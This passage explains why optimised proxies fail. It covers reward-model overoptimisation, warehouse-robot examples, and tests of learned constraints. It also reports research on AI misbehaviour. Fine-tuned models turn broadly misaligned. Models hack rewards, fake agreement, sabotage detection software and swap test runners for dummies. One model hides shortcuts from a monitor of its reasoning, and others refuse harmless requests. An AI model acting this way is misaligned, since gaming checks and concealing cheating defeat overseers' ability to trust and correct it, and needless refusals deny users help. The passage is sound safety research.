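3. The model is wrong by 12 on one example in 10,000, so its average error is 0.0012.
4. A policy that maximises the score chooses the harmful behaviour every time, so its regret is 11.

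If the behaviour were ten times rarer, the average error over the data would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 11 because the policy chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

For a single choice like this one, regret can't exceed

$$\frac{\text{average error}}{\text{share of the rarest behaviour in the data}}$$

which here is 0.0012 divided by 0.0001, or 12. The reason is that the policy can lose no more than the model's combined error on the behaviour it chose and the one it should have chosen, and the model can be very wrong only about behaviours that are rare in the data. The guarantee is useful for a robot with a dozen routes, all of them well recorded. It is nearly worthless for a language model, because almost every possible answer is missing from the data.

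*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which training on preferences makes a language model worse. The model has three possible answers to a question, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it partly rewards an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer.

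Developers usually train such a model to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away. The trained model then gives answer $z$ with probability

$$\pi(z)\propto\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original probability and $r$ the learned reward. A smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. Gans gives the first and last rows of this table, and the formula supplies the others.

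| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Before training, the learned reward looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability across the model's answers. Moderate training on it helps a lot. With very hard training, the model gives only the worst answer, even as the learned reward reaches its highest value.

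### Measuring the rise and fall

OpenAI researchers had already found this pattern in real language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They used it to label the better answer in about 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against each smaller model, the gold model's score for the results rose at first and then fell.

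They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. One of their methods was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one the small model liked best. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under this method followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. They chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still worked at 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak.

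The small models' errors must have been systematic or included rare, very large ones to cause this fall. If a small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, hard optimisation would select partly for high noise, but true quality would still rise on average.

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but the problem has persisted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers can slow the process by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback, but each round helps less.

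Developers now also score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate, harder medical test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600 its training score had risen to 72%, but its test score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

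In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. In their model, the improvement in true quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$ is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes $\ln(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. Data helps, but slowly. If we leave $p$ aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

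These experiments probably understate the problem of omissions. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. trained their small models on a gold model's choices and then used the same gold model to judge the results, so the labels were based on everything that counted in the final judgement. Human raters, by contrast, sometimes overlook things they care about when labelling.

The latest measurement also shows why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the behaviour it produces. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models against two reward models of matched accuracy. Neither checked facts, but one rewarded confident detail and the other rewarded a show of diligence. In 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on the first invented details about things that don't exist. Models trained on the second dodged factual questions in 67% to 98% of tests. Between 41%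 and 66% of the gain in learned reward did not reflect true quality, and the gold score levelled off.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation. Even if optimising against such models causes equally large losses, it can evidently produce different kinds of misbehaviour. An engineer who saw only the two accuracy figures couldn't have predicted which model would lead to invented facts.

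### Discounting rewards that nobody is sure about

If the trouble comes from high scores in unfamiliar places, a robot could trust a score less when there is reason to doubt it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and also simulates three human raters. With the settings in the main experiments, the robot chooses the action with the highest

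$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the estimates and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among the raters. An action with an average estimate of 10 and a total disagreement of 1.5 scores only 4.

In one test, a robot moved around a grid of 100 squares. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for each visit to any of three trap squares, although the true objective penalised those visits. Over the last 100 runs of training, an ordinary learning program entered the traps about 4,290 times and the new method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

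The robot also achieved very little, averaging a reward of 1.23 per run compared with 166 for the ordinary program. Singha explains that the low figure is intentional because the robot avoids the traps' rewards, but a robot that regularly reached a goal worth 10 should have averaged much more than 1.23. On a smaller grid, the average true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return there shrank to 3.2, but the observed return was 9.1, so the gap should be 13.1 by the paper's definition.

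The simulated raters made the test easier, since one of them gave especially erratic ratings at the traps. That explains only part of the result, because on the smaller grid, discounting by the five estimates alone cut trap visits from about 16 per run to 4. Adding the raters' disagreement, $\sigma_h$, cut them to about zero. But real raters who all overlook the same hazard will agree, and then $\sigma_h$ gives no warning.

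### Stopping early

Incomplete proxies are much less of a problem when optimisation is mild. In the warehouse example, stopping at the even split would have produced the best possible robot. Stopping slightly late would have done little harm, since taking another 0.1 units from quiet lowers true value by only 0.0002. In the experiments on language models, too, true quality usually rose before it fell. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

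Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy is safe to follow for a while if it includes the qualities where a little extra effort currently does the most good. At the start of the warehouse example, a unit of effort is worth about 0.35 on speed or clearance but only 0.18 on quiet, so the proxy can safely leave out quiet. When effort is split evenly, a unit is worth 0.25 on all three, and the designers should stop or change the proxy.

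This guarantee assumes that the robot gives up quiet only when the trade is efficient. A robot that might give up a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in speed could do harm from the start, and the only way to rule that out in the model is to switch it off immediately.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Neth suggests continuing until things get worse, then stopping and building a better proxy. But people usually need a proxy because they can't easily tell whether true value is falling. The damage may also appear late or have some other cause. The medical model peaked at step 240, but its training score did not show this, and the researchers knew only because they had a separate test. Frequent checks seem to help. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones when the expected penalty was the same, and that random audits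 were as efficient as targeted ones.

### Limits instead of scores

Engineers can also put a limit on a quality instead of adding it to the score. If the warehouse robot must keep at least 3 units of quiet, the optimiser ends with 3 units of quiet and 4.5 of each of the other two qualities. The true value is 5.97, which is nearly the best possible, even though the proxy still doesn't count quiet.

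But a limit protects only the quality it covers. Suppose the managers require at least 4 units of clearance and still forget about quiet. A robot that maximises speed will then end with 8 units of speed, 4 of clearance and 0 of quiet. The true value of this result is 4.83, slightly worse than the 4.90 the robot reached when clearance was part of the score. In the same way, a learned constraint that leaves out a requirement does not protect that requirement, however strictly the robot obeys the constraint.

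Limiting the goal would also help. If the robot earns nothing extra for more than 4 units of speed or 4 of clearance, it has no reason to take the last 4 units from quiet. But this limit also gives up any real benefit from greater speed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a broader limit, which requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. They prove that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a true gain. They admit that it is hard for a robot to avoid changing a long list of things that nobody has written down. The limit can also prevent useful work, such as replacing the battery in Shah and colleagues' toy train.

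The evidence that limits help is mostly theoretical, and experiments show that the benefit depends heavily on getting the limit right. In Singha's test, a standard method that enforces a cost limit entered the traps about 4,300 times, no better than the ordinary program. Singha notes that such methods assume the constraint has been specified correctly. When Li and colleagues' robots learned a cost that was too low on average, the robots could obey it and still exceed the true limit.

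### Qualities that improve together

The theorem assumes that increasing any attribute always uses up resources, but sometimes improving one attribute also improves another without using more. A robot that brakes more smoothly may be both safer and quieter, in which case rewarding its safety also reduces the noise.

Even when qualities do compete, the proxy and the true value can peak at the same point. Neth gives an example with 5 units to divide between two qualities, one worth twice as much per unit as the other. Maximising a proxy that counts only the more valuable quality puts all 5 units into it, and so does maximising the true value. The omitted quality falls to its minimum, but the true value is still as high as it can be.

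The early rise in the language-model experiments shows that measured and unmeasured qualities often improve together for a while. It's harder to show that they will keep doing so. In Gans's example, true acceptance fell to 0.4 even though the correlation was 0.88 before training. Neth says the first part of the theorem explains why such correlations break: if the robot can gain by trading away the omitted quality, it eventually will.

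Whether rewarding careful driving makes the warehouse robot quieter depends on why careful driving and low noise go together in the recordings. If the robot is quiet because its wheels turn slowly, rewarding slow driving should keep reducing the noise. If the recordings are quiet only because the most careful operators happened to work the night shift, when fewer machines were running, rewarding careful driving won't make the robot quieter.

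## How language models generalise from flawed examples

A language model's training examples, like the recordings of quiet, careful driving, can fit more than one rule. Training fixes the model's behaviour on the examples, but any two rules that agree on all of them have the same training error. Which rule the model follows depends on which is easier to learn given what it has already learned from, including a great deal of writing about villains, cheats and careless experts.

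### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration, using programs trained to play video games with automatically generated levels. In one game, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. In training, going to the end had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

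This is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the program keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal. Training on more varied levels reduced the problem, much as recording deliveries to the yard revealed the rule about the fire exit.

A few unusual levels may not be enough to teach a program to seek the coin, because training usually rewards a high average score. Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 levels out of 1,000. A program that always runs to the end scores only 0.1% below perfect on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes making the shortfall in the worst level as small as possible. The program above would score badly on this measure, since it misses the only coin in the unusual level. In simulated grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust than training on the average, though they didn't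 always find the best policy. Someone still has to make sure the possible levels include some where the coin isn't at the end.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues found a much stranger kind of generalisation in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

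When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. The training examples contained none of this, and Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

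A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was coherent, so that gibberish wouldn't raise the rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1.

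In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code to use in a security course. A model trained on these examples showed hardly any of the broad misbehaviour. The code was nearly the same in both training sets, so it can't have caused the misbehaviour on its own.

### Intention as part of the lesson

The control makes sense if each example is evidence about the kind of person who would write it. Suppose a malicious assistant hides a flaw in half of its programs, while a helpful one leaves a flaw in 1% of them by mistake. After $n$ flawed programs,

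$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}=\text{starting odds}\times\left(\frac{0.50}{0.01}\right)^{n}$$

Even if the odds that an assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at one in a million, four flawed programs make malice about six times as likely as helpfulness. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code, a malicious assistant and a helpful one will both supply it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged.

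The example shows how a model can learn two different lessons from the same code, although training a neural network isn't literally this kind of calculation. The lesson from the first set includes the intention to deceive the user, while the lesson from the second includes only doing what the user asked.

The control result also has a simpler explanation. GPT-4o would probably have given a teacher insecure code even without fine-tuning, so the second set of examples required little change in its behaviour. Less change means fewer side effects, whatever the examples imply about anyone's intentions.

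The control's result also may not hold for smaller models. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, and collected 400 answers from each trained version. The versions trained on undisclosed flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the teaching examples did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The teaching versions should have had the lower rates. Nadaf did find the expected difference with a more sensitive measure, the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. In 69% of question groups, the first step of training on undisclosed flaws raised this measure more than the first step on the teaching examples. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect shared by both kinds of training.

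### A character the model already knew

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why such a narrow lesson spreads to other behaviour. The first, *inference*, is that the model has learned to represent what kind of author it is imitating. Bad examples change that representation, which affects its answers on every subject. The second, *accumulation*, is that training adjusts whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those adjustments happen to affect other behaviour.

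*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides strong support for the idea that a character is involved. The researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 requests for each. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

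They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used to find what people vote for, to compare the model's internal activity before and after training. One feature stood out. They call it the "toxic persona", and it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the trained versions.

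The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a reasoning model a higher reward for wrong answers, without any examples of bad advice to copy. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

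Nadaf looked for that representation before any harmful training by running the same text through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared pattern during training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

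The blocking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left it with nothing to generalise. A better test of the two accounts kept the number of bad examples fixed but spread them over four subjects instead of one. This increased broad misalignment, as we'd expect if the model is inferring what the author is like, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be bad in general than someone who gives it on one.

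The characters probably come from the model's original training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Training a model on these documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Perhaps this is because the pairs present the assistant itself as a villain, rather than only describing villains.

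The same thing happens with harmless data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as though it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model switches characters and that its handling of characters in general also breaks down. Whatever the mechanism, broad misalignment seems hard to avoid once the bad examples are in the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

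### Equal rates, different behaviour

Much of this evidence depends on a few dozen questions or fewer, scored by another language model. Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rates of misalignment change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and that a model that has merely become less capable can look misaligned. They therefore tested eight openly available models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and help with dangerous weapons. They trained each model on 13 sets of examples and left out any test item on the same subject as the training examples.

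The effect persisted despite these precautions. For 12 of the sets, the researchers also trained models on the same requests with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. An engineer who saw only the rate couldn't tell whether a model had started to deceive people or to insult them. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

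It is less clear how often this would happen by accident in ordinary training. Developers rarely train a model only on bad advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

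The same problem can arise more realistically in coding tasks. A developer rewards a model when its program passes a set of tests, and the model may find a way to pass them without completing the task. For example, its program may exit early with a signal that the testing software treats as success. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to fake agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried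 to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Because the training examples were conversations, they fitted a rule about behaving well in general and a rule about behaving well in conversations equally well, and the model followed the narrower rule.

The researchers largely prevented the spread by describing the cheating differently. When they added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As in the teaching control, the behaviour was no evidence of bad character because it was permitted.

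Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, gave the technique its name. The first explains its effect by how much training has to change the model. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time, and each example pushes it towards that answer in proportion to the remaining 99%. If an added instruction raises the starting figure to 70%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.30, so training puts much less pressure on the model to become worse in general. This is the same idea as the duller explanation of the teaching control. It is hard to distinguish from the explanation that the instruction excuses bad behaviour, because asking for bad behaviour also makes it more likely. In the second paper, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

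The technique may teach a model to misbehave whenever something in its instructions resembles the line used in training. It also works only if that line brings out the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many of its instructions failed to do this, possibly because the models refused. Telling a model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

Researchers don't yet know how often learning to cheat leads to wider misconduct. Wang and colleagues found that training on cheating in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result on openly available models have had mixed success. In one attempt, a model went as far as replacing the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success, yet it scored about zero on evaluations of wider misconduct. Training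 it to cheat under instructions that called cheating evil didn't raise that score. This is hard to explain on the inference account, because breaking such an explicit rule should be strong evidence of bad character. However, the researchers hadn't given the model any documents about cheating, which may matter if such documents are what link cheating to villainy.

### A rule about mentioning shortcuts

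Whether penalising a model for cheating works depends on which part of its output is checked for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

A made-up example shows what a model learns when it is penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and the model loses 5 points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

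- An honest attempt earns 6.
- A shortcut that the model mentions earns 5.
- A shortcut that it doesn't mention earns 10.

The intended rule was "don't take shortcuts", but "don't mention shortcuts" avoids the penalty just as well and earns more.

According to a Google report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

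If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, we can combine these numbers. For every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. Someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a great improvement, even though the model was cheating more than before.

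Google also describes a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other.

This is the same kind of distortion as the warehouse robot's, which avoids the yellow sign instead of the water. It is worse in one respect, because the model's reasoning was one of the best ways to find out about the hazard, while the sign was only a poor guide to it.

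### Refusing a word instead of a harm

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Many of the harmful requests in the training data contain words such as "kill" or "bomb", so a model can do well on the examples by refusing requests that contain those words. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) searched the vocabulary of several small open models for words that trigger refusals, and found harmless requests that the models refused because of a single word. The same sensitivity also makes the models less safe, because replacing the most alarming word in a harmful request made them refuse less often and give slightly more harmful responses. A rule about words can therefore block some harmless requests and miss harmful ones phrased in mild language.

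Large commercial models have improved so much that older tests of whether they refuse harmless requests are close to useless, but harder tests still find failures. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Anthropic's Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that earlier models tended to refuse. Users got no help with 23.6% of these requests. The model itself refused 6.2%, and a separate classifier, which screens requests and can stop an answer, blocked the other 17.4%. Retraining the model to refuse less often would therefore leave about three-quarters of these failures in place.

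The same confusion between words and meaning can distort measurements of refusal. A common method counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with a typical refusal phrase. Over a larger set of requests, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge of the full answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then helped anyway. The method undercounted refusals by Opus 5, giving 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational tone.

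Raters who vote against refusals push models in the opposite direction, but their votes don't show which refusals were mistaken. Giving reasons might show this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on bare refusals, on explanations, and on both together, with the aim of reducing false refusals. An explanation at least identifies the potential harm, which a model can't learn from "I can't help with that" alone.

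### When the intended rule does spread

The effects of good examples can spread as widely as those of bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. Even good examples on unrelated subjects helped. This makes sense if bad examples work by bringing out a bad character in the model, because a few good examples could then bring back the helpful one.

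*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. The researchers trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery vanished, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. The model had apparently learned something about length as well as about advice. Wang and colleagues used different data, so this doesn't refute their result, but it shows that the effect of a superficial difference can easily be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

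In several of these experiments, giving a reason for the flawed examples limited the harm they did. A sentence saying the code was for a security course changed what GPT-4o learned from 6,000 programs, and a line of permission removed most of the wider misconduct in Anthropic's study. Some developers now use training on written principles as a remedy, which relies on the same effect.

Developers also seem to be making progress against cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. That average could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that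 has learned not to cheat in 23 scenarios and always cheats in the other two.

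## Testing a learned constraint for what it leaves out

Gray Swan could count how often a model cheated because it had defined cheating in advance. For a constraint learned from people, there is rarely a known correct answer to compare against. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers obey, so researchers can't check whether an algorithm has inferred the right ones from recordings of their driving.

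### Planting a constraint

In their 2022 benchmark, Liu and colleagues chose a constraint for each simulated task and recorded an expert program that obeyed it. They then checked whether a policy trained under the constraint inferred from those recordings also obeyed the original constraint.

Five of the tasks use simulated robots with a limit on how far they may go in one direction. Two more use a car in motorway traffic recreated from German recordings. In one, the car must stay below 40 m/s (144 km/h), and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other cars. There are also four small grid mazes, where the researchers could draw the learned constraint next to the planted one.

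The benchmark's two main metrics are the violation rate and the reward that the policy collects before it first breaks the limit. Both are needed because a robot that stands still never breaks a limit but earns almost nothing. The table shows the violation rates for four methods: one that subtracts a penalty from the reward (GACL), one that trains a classifier to tell the expert's runs from others (BC2L), the likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues (MECL), and a version of MECL that estimates a range of possible constraints (VICRL).

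| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Car, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Car, distance limit | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method did best everywhere, though VICRL usually combined few violations with a good reward. GACL had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, but its reward was about −19 with the speed limit and −17 with the distance limit, while the other methods scored between −1 and 5. GACL's car also left the road far more often. The violation rate didn't reflect this because it counted only violations of the limit the researchers had added.

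A method that does well on this benchmark can recover a simple limit from an expert that obeys it, and a method that fails on the Swimmer probably isn't ready for a warehouse. But a good score is weak evidence about intended safety, partly because of how the researchers chose the limits. They set each one by experiment so that a program that didn't account for it would tend to break it, since otherwise there would be nothing to measure. So the benchmark contains no rules like the one about the fire exit, which nobody had any reason to break.

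The researchers also had to choose motorway limits that suited the training method. The usual advice is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings. When they tried 60 metres, even the expert program that had been given the limit drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres, so a car with a perfect score might follow at a third of the recommended distance.

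The mazes show that a policy can behave correctly under the wrong constraint. Most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but learned constraints that differed a lot from the planted ones and were usually too large.

Newer tests have the same problems. A 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten robot tasks, some with limits on speed or joint angle, but researchers built in all of these limits too. Liu and colleagues add that hardly anyone has studied how well learned constraints carry over to real machines. In May 2026, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* still used a standard grid world. In October, Zhang and colleagues added a simulated quadcopter to their tests of Counterfactual KKT, again with an unsafe area they marked out themselves.

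To find out what a constraint leaves out, engineers have to compare it with what people want. Five tests can help, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

### Score the constraint against the hazard list

Engineers can test a learned constraint without running the robot if they have a list of hazards written by people who haven't seen the constraint. For each hazard, they describe some situations that break the safety requirement and some very similar ones that don't, then check which ones the constraint allows. They need both kinds because a constraint that forbids everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous situations. If the robot must not block a fire exit, for example, they could describe it in the doorway and then a metre to one side. A constraint that allows both positions leaves out the requirement, and one that forbids both is too restrictive.

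Distortions take more care. The yellow sign always stood by the wet floor in the warehouse recordings, so the engineers have to separate the two:

| Situation | Intended rule | Rule that tracks the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor with a sign | Forbids | Forbids |
| Dry floor without a sign | Allows | Allows |
| Wet floor without a sign | Forbids | Allows |
| Dry floor with a sign | Allows | Forbids |

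The recordings contain only the first two situations, where the rules agree. The rule about the sign would therefore make no errors on recordings the engineers had held back from training.

It's best to report which items failed instead of an average. A constraint that handles nine hazards out of ten scores 90% even if the one it misses is the most serious, such as a blocked fire exit.

This test can't find a hazard that is missing from the list. It also doesn't work on a system like Tesla's, which has no separate constraint to test. A robot can have a perfect constraint and still violate it, so engineers also need to watch what the robot does.

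### Put something valuable behind each hazard

The warehouse robot stayed away from the fire exit because going that way was slow. To find out whether it also has a rule about the exit, engineers can add a reward bonus in a simulator for a delivery just outside the exit, retrain the robot under the learned constraint, and see which way it goes. Then they can double the bonus and try again.

A robot without a rule uses the exit as soon as the shortcut earns it any net bonus. A robot that has learned a penalty of 1.5 uses it only when the shortcut is worth more than 1.5, and a robot with a real ban never uses it, however large the bonus. The test therefore shows managers how large a bonus would lead the robot to break each requirement, which is more useful than a pass or a fail. A threshold of 1.5 might be reasonable for scuffing the floor, but it would be unacceptable for blocking a fire exit.

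Engineers can also put bonuses in safe places that no demonstrator visited. If the robot ignores a large bonus in the second dry aisle, the constraint is probably too strict.

Researchers have paid less attention to changes in the reward than to changes in the environment. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method designed to make learned constraints more robust, and notes that it handles changes in how the environment responds to actions but not changes in the reward.

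Engineers can learn little from bonuses about whether a learned constraint includes duties to act. To test whether a robot raises an alarm when it breaks down in a doorway, for example, they have to make it break down there.

### Change the machine

Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint often has one machine's stopping distance built into it. Engineers can check for this by giving a simulated robot a heavier load, worn brakes or a slippery floor while keeping the constraint unchanged.

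A robot that checks only its current state can obey the learned constraint until it's too late to stop, like the truck following the car's rule. The engineers therefore have to count collisions instead of violations of the constraint.

Liu and colleagues ran a milder test, adding random noise to their robots' movements. The methods mostly still worked until the noise became large, and some broke the limit less often because the noise made their constraints stricter. But random noise differs from worn brakes, which lengthen every stop, because it is as likely to slow a robot down as to speed it up.

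Changing the robot won't reveal that a rule about the fire exit is missing, because a heavier robot is no more likely to go there than a lighter one.

### Inspect what the constraint rates safest

Engineers can also search for hazards that nobody has thought of. They use the simulator to find situations with a very low learned cost and a high reward, and show these situations to people who know the work. Training will steer the robot towards them, so a mistake in the learned cost does the most harm there.

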